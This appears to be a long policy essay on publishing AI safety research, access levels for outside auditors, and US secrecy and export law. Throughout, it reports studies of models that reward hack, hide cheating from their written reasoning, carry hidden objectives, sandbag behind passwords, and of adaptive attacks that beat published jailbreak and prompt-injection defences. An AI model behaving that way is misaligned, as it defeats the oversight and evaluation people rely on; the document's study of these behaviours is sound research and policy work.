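A result is harder to replicate when a company publishes it without enough detail. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also became misaligned in other ways. Researchers call this cheating reward hacking, because the model earns the reward for a task without solving it.

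Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They had neither Claude's weights nor the details of Anthropic's training, so they rebuilt the experiment using open-weight models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, following Anthropic's paper wherever it gave enough information.

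The models learned to cheat fairly reliably but did not consistently become misaligned. One 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague in 65% of trials on one test, yet gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of Betley and colleagues' questions. The results also differed from Anthropic's in that two of the four models became more misaligned just from reading invented documents about cheating, before practising it.

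There are at least two plausible explanations. Smaller models might be less prone to this kind of misalignment, or Anthropic's result might depend on some feature of its training that the outside researchers could not copy. They could test the first explanation with larger models, but only Anthropic has the information needed to check the second directly. The outside researchers published their code and some of their trained models, which makes their partial failure much easier for others to investigate.

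### How open tools exposed a weak method

Publication also lets outsiders find out that a popular method is less useful than it looks. Researchers wrote many papers on improving sparse autoencoders, but mostly judged the results by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations. Reconstruction accuracy doesn't measure whether the features help with a real task.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simple alternatives on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They trained some probes on autoencoder features and used five standard methods to train others directly on the activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B. They repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1 8B.

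The study tested whether a researcher would benefit from having the autoencoder probes as an extra option. For each task, it selected the probe that did best on one set of examples and measured that probe's accuracy on another set, both with and without the autoencoder probes among the choices.

Having an extra probe to choose from can make the result worse. Suppose an autoencoder probe scores 0.91 on the first set and a simple probe scores 0.90, so the researcher chooses the autoencoder probe. If the probes then score 0.87 and 0.90 on the second set, the researcher would have done better with only the simple probe.

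With plenty of good data, the autoencoder probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including it slightly reduced the average score. It did not help on average when examples were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled. Autoencoder probes often did worse than simple ones when the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language.

The group, led by researchers at MIT, could run this test with few resources because Google had released Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope. Its paper came out a month before Google DeepMind's team reported its own disappointing results. If Google had published only its favourable results, outsiders would have had to train their own autoencoders to dispute them.

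The test measured how well sparse autoencoders detect properties that researchers have already labelled, so it does not show that the autoencoders are useless. Wang and colleagues instead used one to search for a cause that nobody had labelled. That may be a better use for them, and the later work on open-weight models gives some support for it.

### Why researchers publish defences

A safeguard against misuse needs a different kind of test, because attackers can adapt once they know how the safeguard works. Researchers usually distinguish jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model break its developer's rules, from prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads for a user.

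Many papers test a defence against a fixed collection of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. The attacks got past all 12, with success rates above 90% against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. In a red-teaming competition with more than 500 participants, people also succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

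These figures are strong evidence that the original tests were too easy. They do not mean that an ordinary attacker would succeed nine times out of ten. The researchers assumed that attackers had a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken rather than estimate the resources needed to break it. They also measured success differently for different defences, so the rates are a poor guide to which defence is best.

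Testers can adapt to a defence much more effectively if they know its design, so computer-security researchers generally assume attackers know it too. The open review of ciphers relies on the same assumption. A developer could share the design privately with a few testers, but the developer would then choose who looks for weaknesses and might control whether anyone hears about them.

Several of the researchers who tested the 12 defences worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so companies benefit from published defences too. Nobody can infer from the study how well the companies' unpublished safeguards would do. They might be stronger than the published ones, or might simply not have faced comparable public tests.

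### What companies already hold back

In early April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that management delayed some papers by up to six months and blocked others, mainly to protect Google's commercial interests.

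The restrictions reportedly affected unfavourable results as well as trade secrets. According to Sherwood News, in *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models performing worse and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. All three accounts rely on the same Financial Times story, and none gives the number of affected safety papers. But a policy of suppressing evidence of weaknesses would affect safety research more than most subjects, since much of that research aims to find weaknesses.

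In 2026 companies also had security reasons for withholding results. The clearest case is Anthropic and OpenAI's decision in December not to publish their methods for finding cryptographic weaknesses. Companies may keep whole models private too. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that some staff thought certain models were too dangerous to release. If a company never releases a model, outsiders can learn about its behaviour only from what the company publishes or from testers it lets in.

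### Google's disclosure about written reasoning

Companies also publish safety findings that outsiders cannot make. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google penalized a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working out an answer. Developers often read this text to look for cheating.

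Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, language about cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty had trained the model to stop mentioning its cheating. Google cites the incident as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

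The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google sells, so it is not evidence that Gemini hides its cheating. The result is still useful to other developers, who might make the same mistake without noticing. Outsiders could not have discovered the mistake because they do not see Google's internal training runs.

They could, however, test whether the same thing happens elsewhere. Golechha and colleagues found a related problem in their open-weight models. A common training setting that discourages a model from moving too far from its starting point sometimes produced models that cheated while their reasoning described an honest attempt. The cause differed from Google's, but open models and training code make it possible to study both.

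Google's disclosure is also some evidence that the company does not suppress every embarrassing result, but Google still decides which ones to reveal. A legal restriction on publishing training methods could make that problem worse by giving companies a reason to leave out details that other developers need.

### Helping attackers and training to the test

Publication also helps people with bad intentions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) acknowledges that emergent misalignment gives them an easy way to make a model broadly misaligned. It adds that several methods can quickly realign the model, but these are of little use if the person who controls the model wants it misaligned.

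The extra danger is probably small for open-weight models, because users can already remove their safeguards cheaply. It is greater for closed models that customers can fine-tune, because a company that screens training data for violent or hateful text might overlook subtly flawed answers on another subject. But a company that had never heard of emergent misalignment would have no reason to look for it. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic-persona feature sometimes revealed misalignment before their ordinary tests did, which gives companies a way to screen fine-tuned models as well as the data.

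Deciding whether to publish is harder for working attacks than for general findings. Readers can learn most of what *The Attacker Moves Second* shows from its success rates, without reading any of the attacks. Researchers could give the full attacks only to the developers who have to fix the weaknesses. Other outsiders would then find it harder to check the results, but this would do much less damage than keeping the whole study secret.

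The second objection is that once a test is public, developers will train their models to pass it, either deliberately or because the questions end up in the training data. There is good reason to worry about this, since the gap between open-weight and closed models is smaller on public tests than on private ones, as the previous section described, and the 12 defences did far better against familiar attacks than against new ones.

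The same problem could affect research on emergent misalignment. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the two newest models were the least susceptible. Their developers might have improved their training methods, or the models might have been exposed to well-known examples of emergent misalignment. The trend does not hold across all eight models, and its cause is unknown.

Researchers can reduce the problem by writing new questions, as Schreiber and Goldstein did, and keeping some of them private. But private questions make it harder to catch a researcher who chose them to exaggerate a result. Readers could see the difference between 20% and 6% in the original study because Betley and colleagues reported both sets of questions. A sensible compromise is to publish the rules for writing and scoring the questions, along with the results for every question, and to release the questions once a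 new set replaces them.

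## What outside evaluators and red teams can test at each level of access

When a model is closed, the access its developer grants determines how far outsiders can use published methods and which conclusions they can defend. An evaluator with an ordinary customer account can ask the model any public set of test questions, but she cannot run a probe on it. She often cannot tell whether a wrong answer means the model lacks an ability or a safeguard blocked the right one.

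### What each level can show

The usual classification of access comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). The paper takes black-, grey- and white-box access from software testing and adds two categories. With "de facto white-box" access, an auditor can run any computation on a model's internals but cannot copy the weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and uses the model, such as training data, code and the results of internal tests.

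A black-box auditor can prove that a failure exists by producing it, and she can estimate how often it happens. If she draws 1,000 prompts at random from a service's traffic and sees no failures, she can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, because at that rate she would see no failures only 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). On a service with 10 million conversations a day, a rate just under 0.3% would still mean nearly 30,000 failures daily. The estimate also applies only to prompts like those in her sample, so she could easily miss a rare trigger like "marmalade" in the spam filter.

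*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. Black-box tests can include the filters and instructions that users encounter around a model, which studying the weights alone would miss. But the results are only reliable if the model behaves the same way when it is being tested. Apollo Research doubted this when it evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model's low rates of deception might have been due to its awareness of the test.

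With grey-box access, the auditor might also see the probability of each word. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of beginning its answer with a particular harmful sentence. From samples alone, she would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the service returned probabilities, she could calculate the sentence's probability from a single run by multiplying the probabilities of its words. For a three-word sentence with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 2%, the product is 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. This works only for wording she has thought of in advance.

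White-box access lets an auditor use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, and retrain the model to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. It can also help her argue that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. An auditor with black-box access can compare the model's answers to conservatives and liberals, but if she finds no difference, that result applies only to the conversations she tried. With white-box access, she can also train a probe to distinguish the two groups using the model's activations. If the probe can't, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers, although the probe may have been badly trained.

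Open-weight models partly make up for missing access to closed ones. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open-weight model and then trying them on the closed models. Limiting open releases would therefore also weaken black-box red-teaming.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* updates the classification by separating access to the model, information about it and time to test it, then combining them into three levels. The last two columns of the table below follow from the techniques that each level permits.

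| Level | What the evaluator gets | What she can conclude | What she still cannot conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, including versions without refusal training; the model's written reasoning; basic information | The model has a certain ability or an obvious weakness | The model lacks a dangerous ability or a hidden trigger |
| AL2 | Also word probabilities, fine-tuning and a description of the company's own tests | A behaviour is rare, or an ability stays weak after some retraining | Why the model behaves as it does |
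| AL3 | Also activations, gradients, a breakdown of the training data and full internal reports | A particular internal cause is responsible, or a company's claim matches its records | The model has no hidden objective at all |

The versions without refusal training matter a lot at the first level. Evaluators testing for dangerous abilities usually want to know whether the model could do a task, and they learn little about that when the ordinary version refuses.

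The two papers draw the line between grey-box and white-box access differently. The 2024 paper counts all fine-tuning as white-box, while the 2026 paper counts ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box and fine-tuning with a custom training objective as white-box. If a report mentions only "grey-box access", that access may or may not have included fine-tuning.

*Expanding External Access* describes the second level of access as clearly feasible for companies. As of January 2026, it reports no case of an external evaluator trying white-box methods on a closed model. Almost everything outsiders know about how well these methods work in audits comes from open-weight models or developers' own experiments.

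### Anthropic's auditing game

The best-known experiment of this kind tested the auditors rather than the model. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a model with a known fault and asked four teams, who did not know what the fault was, to find it.

The fault involved reward models, which developers use during training to score answers by how much people would probably like them. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate or answers that recommend a film. They then trained it to exploit many of these flaws and conceal why. The model also exploited flaws that the second stage had never rewarded, which suggests it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly, not just a list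 of habits.

All three teams that could examine the weights and search the training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, attributes the three teams' success largely to the samples of training data.

The game is good evidence that a black-box audit can miss a serious fault, but weaker evidence about which kind of extra access helps. The losing team lacked both the weights and the data, so nobody can tell which it needed more. Only one team had this limited access, and another might have done better with it.

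The training data was unusually helpful too, because it contained documents that described the flaws outright. A company that had accidentally given a model a bad objective would probably have no such documents.

### Later games

Anthropic repeated the game with AI auditors, which can attempt it many times without remembering the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. The rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and another process pooled their findings. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning. The researchers had used the game while developing the agents, so the agents may succeed less often on an unfamiliar model.

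Outsiders could not check any of this on Anthropic's model, but a public replication appeared in December 2025. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same invented documents and released the model and its data. In the original study, two black-box techniques had revealed something about the flaws in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. Both almost always failed on the new model.

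An existing sparse autoencoder looked more promising. One of its features was active both when the model exploited a flaw and when it read the documents about the flaws. But the researchers already knew what to look for, and the same feature responds to chemistry and other technical subjects. They did not rerun the game with human teams, so it is unclear whether anyone would have recognised what the feature indicated. In the original game, the interpretability tool had been trained on the invented documents, which gave its users an extra advantage.

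In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues ran a harder game at the UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation FAR.AI. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which performed worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives.

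The auditors first had 160 person-hours to question the models and probe their activations. They classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three honest models. A probe correctly indicated sandbagging in one model, but the distracting habits also set off false alarms, so access to activations was not enough. The auditors then had another 80 person-hours in which they could fine-tune the models, and they classified two of the five correctly, slightly worse than the average from tossing a coin.

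Fine-tuning was much more useful than this score suggests. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It also improved some honest models, so it was a poor way to tell which models were sandbagging. But an evaluator of dangerous abilities mainly needs to know what a model can do at its best, so she could use the method without deciding whether the model had been hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues caution that models with a password may be easier to restore than ones that sandbag for their own reasons, and that a single game with one team of auditors cannot give reliable error rates.

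The most direct evidence against the need for white-box access comes from *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to confess. An AI auditor then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the behaviour.

With an ordinary chat interface, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second AI model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, which requires only black-box access. White-box tools helped with some models but made little difference overall, and steering towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

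The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a more capable model might make better use of the white-box tools. Haiku also had trouble separating useful evidence from noise, which is more a weakness of the auditor than of the access. But a developer could reasonably cite the study if an evaluator demanded access to activations without explaining how she would use them.

The best tool fed the model raw text without the usual markers for the user's and assistant's turns, which chat services do not generally allow. Even a black-box evaluator may therefore need the developer's help. The researchers built all 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, which they could do only because Meta had released its weights.

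### Contracts and time limits

The private agreements that give evaluators special access often include non-disclosure terms and usually allow little time. *Expanding External Access* reports that external evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4, and that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations.

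A week is enough to run existing tests, but rarely to write new ones, fix those that break and rerun them. An evaluator with little time may be unable to make use of activations or a large file of internal documents, so deeper access without more time would achieve little. Over a longer period, however, the developer may keep changing the model, and the evaluator may end up testing a version that nobody will use.

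Government institutes have had some of the deepest access. Anthropic and OpenAI have given the UK and US institutes several versions of their safeguards, along with details of how the safeguards work and the scores they assign. METR has relied on a company's word for some things. OpenAI once confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results, but it did not show METR all of those results. The confirmation gives some assurance because lying would be risky for a company, but METR could not check it.

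Agreements can also give the developer some control over publication. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report because METR had received sensitive information. OpenAI had a similar right to redact the report on the Hugging Face break-in. Readers of such a report can't tell whether the company would have approved a more damaging one.

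Developers have good reasons to review reports. An evaluator may have learned the details of a dangerous biological test or how to get past a safeguard. Even the probabilities a model assigns to words can be sensitive, because researchers have used them to work out parts of a closed model's design. A right to remove specific secrets would deal with these risks, while a right to approve the whole report would also let the company block conclusions.

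Another weakness is that few people can repeat the work. A second evaluator would need a separate agreement with the developer, who might have changed or withdrawn the model by then. The UK AI Security Institute lists protection from such changes as an advantage of open-weight models, and says some of its safety research requires access to model weights.

### Terms of service and safe harbours

A red team without an agreement with the company can attack a closed model through a customer account, but this may violate the terms of service, which commonly forbid users from trying to get around safeguards. The company might close the account halfway through a study or, in principle, sue.

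In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal safe harbour, in which a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting weaknesses, and a technical safe harbour, in which it promises not to suspend their accounts for the research. A university or another independent body could approve applicants, or researchers could appeal against a suspension, so that companies could not simply choose friendly researchers.

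Conventional computer security offers a partial precedent. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law. Private companies can still sue, so AI researchers would also want a company's promise not to sue them.

An attacker's first hundred prompts can look just like a researcher's. If companies exempted everyone who claimed to be doing research, attackers would make the same claim. Having researchers register in advance would help, but it would exclude people who discover a weakness by accident. Companies could also keep blocking the most dangerous answers while promising not to punish the person who asked.

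A safe harbour would not give anyone deeper access, and a company cannot waive government restrictions on publication. A researcher with a safe harbour from OpenAI could still break an export rule or a secrecy order by publishing her results.

### Substitutes for open release

Four arrangements could replace some of what researchers get from open weights. Each gives the developer more control but lacks something that external research needs.

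**Structured access.** OpenAI's fine-tuning service is a working example. Schreiber and Goldstein used it to retrain GPT-4o without having the weights, but they could not save copies of the model during training or look at its activations. The developer decides which functions to offer, what they cost and when to withdraw them. Nationality rules, such as the June 2026 export order to Anthropic, can also end access.

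**Remote white-box services.** NDIF already provides remote white-box access to open-weight models, but those models would become outdated if developers stopped releasing new ones. A developer that offered the same service for a closed model would have to be careful about what the service returned.

For example, the first step of the toy spam filter multiplies the number of links by 2 and the number of earlier emails from the sender by −1. Someone who could read the result of that step would need only two emails to recover both weights. An email with one link from a new sender gives 2, and an email with no links from someone who has emailed once before gives −1. A language model has billions of weights and its calculations are much harder to reverse, but Casper and colleagues warn that certain combinations of internal values could let an auditor reconstruct weights.

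One proposed alternative is to give auditors complete access to a mock model and mock data. They write and debug their tests on these, then send the code to the developer, who runs it on the real model. This protects the weights well, but auditors cannot easily investigate unexpected results, and they have to trust that the developer ran their code on the right model.

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. A developer could load its model's weights and an evaluator could load test questions. Both would see only the results, so the developer could not train on the questions. According to *Expanding External Access*, enclaves still need to become more efficient for large computations and require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

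A secure room is a low-tech version that already works. Casper and colleagues compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. In AI, the closest example is the investigation at OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face break-in. The room protected OpenAI's secrets, but OpenAI also controlled what was in it. Unlike nuclear inspectors, whose access is backed by treaties, AI investigators have to be invited. A foreign researcher might also need an export licence to view what is on the screen.

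**Tiered licences.** Under a tiered licence, the developer gives copies of the weights only to approved people. Meta tried this in February 2023 with its first LLaMA model, which researchers could apply to use for non-commercial work. Those approved got full white-box access on their own computers, which none of the other arrangements provides. Someone posted the weights publicly within about two weeks.

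*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes a more elaborate system of tiered access, run by public bodies. Anyone could download the weakest models, researchers would register to use stronger ones, and only vetted organisations could use the strongest, which they could not download. Auditors and red teams would have structured access to the upper two tiers. This is still a proposal, and its effects would depend largely on who counted as a legitimate researcher. Biologists have more experience with such systems because they have managed access to sensitive data for years.

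A tiered licence is the best of the four for replication, since two approved groups can run the same experiment on identical weights. It is also the hardest to enforce, because one dishonest recipient can undo it.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Government evaluators can sometimes publish a useful result before a model's weights are released. The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a joint evaluation of the model's cyber abilities, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026).

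Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall in a study of cyberattack ability, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). It still did better than GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, and set a new high for open-weight models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

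The institutes also tested whether Kimi K3 could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model completed the attack in one of ten attempts, after the evaluators had given it initial access to the network. This proves that the model can complete the attack on a deliberately vulnerable network, but ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often it would succeed. The true rate could be anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%. The nine failures are not very reassuring, since anyone with the weights could later train the model to do better.

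Moonshot released the weights under a custom licence, so outsiders can test the same model. One of the benchmarks, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University rather than from either government. But the American models in the comparison are unnamed, so outsiders cannot repeat that half of it.

### Executive Order 14409

The US government has been much less open about how it tests American models. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump told the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026).

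The order also called for a voluntary framework under which companies could ask whether a model was above the threshold, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and help choose those partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. Critics doubt that the framework is voluntary in practice. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system.

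The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner listed the unanswered questions, including whether companies could still share covered models with foreign governments. If they cannot, the UK AI Security Institute might lose its early access to American models.

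The official justification explains the order better than it explains the secrecy. A White House spokeswoman called the order a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. A Semafor columnist argued more specifically that the tests give the government a head start on new cyber abilities, which it could use for attack and defence and would naturally want to keep private. Publishing the benchmark could also show attackers which weaknesses the agency worries about and let developers train their models to score just below the threshold.

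These are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but weaker reasons to keep the framework secret, since it presumably consists largely of procedures. Evaluators could learn how long the government tests a model, or whether it tests a version without safeguards, without seeing any of the questions. The same columnist pointed out that countries don't approve medicines or cars by secret methods.

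Suppose the threshold is 60% on the classified benchmark and a new model scores 55%. The public would learn at most that the model is not covered. Outsiders could not tell whether the questions were good, whether the testers had elicited the model's full ability or whether officials had recently changed the threshold. The EU's main criterion for its strictest rules is easier to check. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, and outsiders can estimate that number even if the company does not publish it. Training compute is a crude measure of danger, but people outside the company can dispute whether a particular model exceeds the threshold.

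After a model's release, outsiders can run public tests such as ExploitBench. If a model scored very well but the government had not designated it, they would have grounds to ask why not. They could not prove that the government had made a mistake, because the classified benchmark might measure something else. They would not have this evidence for models that a company never releases to the public.

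The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept claims about AI just because an institution makes them. The government could do much to address this without revealing the benchmark. It could publish how many models it has tested, what level of access it had and how often its testers disagreed. It could also let cleared experts from outside the agency examine the questions. These experts could find errors that nobody else could, but they would need permission to disclose them.

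## How classification and export law reach unclassified research

The NSA can keep its benchmark secret because the government created it. Officials have much less power over a paper by a university group that studies an open-weight model with private money, because the group uses nothing that belongs to the government. They could still try to restrict the paper under the rules on classification, nuclear secrets, patents or exports. A typical university paper on AI falls outside all four sets of rules, but its authors can lose that protection by accepting money, information or access to a model.

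### Classification by executive order

American presidents set most of the rules on classification. Under the Obama administration's Executive Order 13526 (2009), information can be classified only if it meets four conditions. An official with classification authority must decide to classify it. The information must belong to the government, come from work done by or for it, or be under its control. It must fall into one of the order's eight categories. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could cause.

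The order's categories of classifiable information include cryptology, weaknesses in infrastructure and scientific matters relating to national security, so they could cover a lot of AI research. But the order applies only to information the government owns or controls, which excludes most university papers. If a group trains a deception probe on Llama with its own money, officials cannot classify the paper under the order, however dangerous they think it is.

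Federal funding makes this less certain, because the terms of a grant might mean that the researchers did the work "for" the government. The order's sanctions also apply to grantees and contractors, as well as officials. A grantee who believes her result should be secret must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The order also bars officials from classifying basic research not clearly connected to national security, or anything else if they have significant doubt about the need. But it gives researchers no right to enforce these limits in court.

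Outside experts are more likely to become subject to classification rules by receiving secret information. Anyone who summarises a classified document must copy its markings onto the summary, so an expert who saw the NSA's benchmark would have to treat a report on its questions as classified too. She would also have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against a former CIA officer who had published a book without submitting it for review, even though the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information.

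Classification lasts 10 years by default, and officials can set it at up to 25. If they had been able to classify the emergent misalignment finding in February 2025, it would have stayed secret until 2035 unless they released it early. By then the models in the study would mainly be of historical interest.

### Secrecy by statute

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 goes much further than the executive order. It makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government or seen a secret document. Lawyers call this information "born secret". Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* that anyone who communicates it commits a crime if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe the information will be used to do so. The Attorney General can also ask a court to block the disclosure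 in advance.

In 1979, the U.S. government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on interviews and public sources, but the government argued that combining ideas nobody had published together before was dangerous. A federal judge blocked the article. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on it.

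Zhang and Henderson argue that the same reasoning could apply to a language model that assembles a weapon design from public facts. If users could extract the design from an open-weight model, the weights might be born secret. With a closed model, the developer could filter the answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. This is an untested reading of a law that Congress wrote long before language models existed.

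The legal risk for external researchers is fairly narrow. A red team that got a model to produce a plausible nuclear bomb design could break the law by publishing the transcript, and it might not know whether the design was accurate enough for the law to apply. A paper that reported only how often the model complied would be much safer. Research on deception, sandbagging or emergent misalignment has nothing to do with nuclear weapons, so Congress would have to pass a new law to make it "born secret", meaning classified from the moment it is created.

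The nuclear precedent also shows the limits of controlling information. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources. The government classified his work, but Phillips concluded that the government needed stronger controls on plutonium. An AI law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act would be even harder to make effective, because repeating an experiment on a small language model doesn't require a hard-to-obtain material like plutonium.

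The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 can also cover private work, but only if the inventor applies for a patent. If a defence agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret for up to a year, and it can renew the order. Violating an order can lead to two years in prison. A university that files an application before its paper comes out therefore risks an order that blocks publication. It can avoid that risk by publishing the method without seeking a patent.

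### Published information and fundamental research

Export law is more relevant than classification to ordinary AI research because it applies to private work and restricts sharing within a laboratory. The Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the regulations.

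Telling a foreign colleague in the United States about controlled technology is a deemed export, which BIS's *Export* treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under BIS's *Release*, a conversation can be enough, as can letting someone look at equipment or a screen that reveals the technology. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt, as are some refugees and others with protected status, according to the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule*.

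Two exclusions protect most academic work, one of which covers published information. Under *Published*, a section of the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), unclassified technology or software is outside export control once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website is enough. The exclusion also covers drafts that researchers send to co-authors, journals or conferences intending to make them public if accepted, so a researcher can email such a draft to a reviewer in Beijing without a licence.

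Open weights on a public website fit this definition well, although the section does not mention them. Weights released under a restricted licence, like those of Meta's first LLaMA model, fit less well. Some encryption software is an exception, as are files that a machine can use to make a gun. Both remain controlled even after someone posts them online.

The fundamental research exclusion protects work before publication. It appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) under the heading *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. Fundamental research means science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons. Anything that arises during such research is outside export control if the researchers intend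 to publish it, whether or not they work at a university.

The exclusion covers what the researchers produce, but not controlled technology that someone gives them for the project. This matters a lot for research on closed models. If a developer shares unpublished details of its safeguards, discussing them with a foreign student could be a deemed export even though the student's own findings are exempt.

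### A lab that accepts pre-publication review

Suppose a professor at an American university wants to test deception probes on a closed model. The developer will let her lab record the model's activations if she lets it review the paper before publication. The other members of her lab are an American, a Brazilian with a US green card, an Indian doctoral student and a Chinese postdoctoral researcher who has since become a permanent resident of Canada.

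Without the review, the results would be fundamental research and all five could discuss them freely. With it, everything depends on the wording of the contract:

| What the contract allows before publication | Does the exclusion survive? |
|---|---|
| The developer may delay the paper briefly to protect patent rights | Yes |
| The developer may check only for confidential information that it gave the lab | Yes, if the developer counts as a sponsor of the research |
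| The developer may remove anything non-public, including the lab's own discoveries | Probably not |
| The developer may approve or reject the whole paper | No, unless it gives up that right or approves publication |
| The lab voluntarily submits the paper to the US government | Yes, once the lab releases the paper in line with the review |

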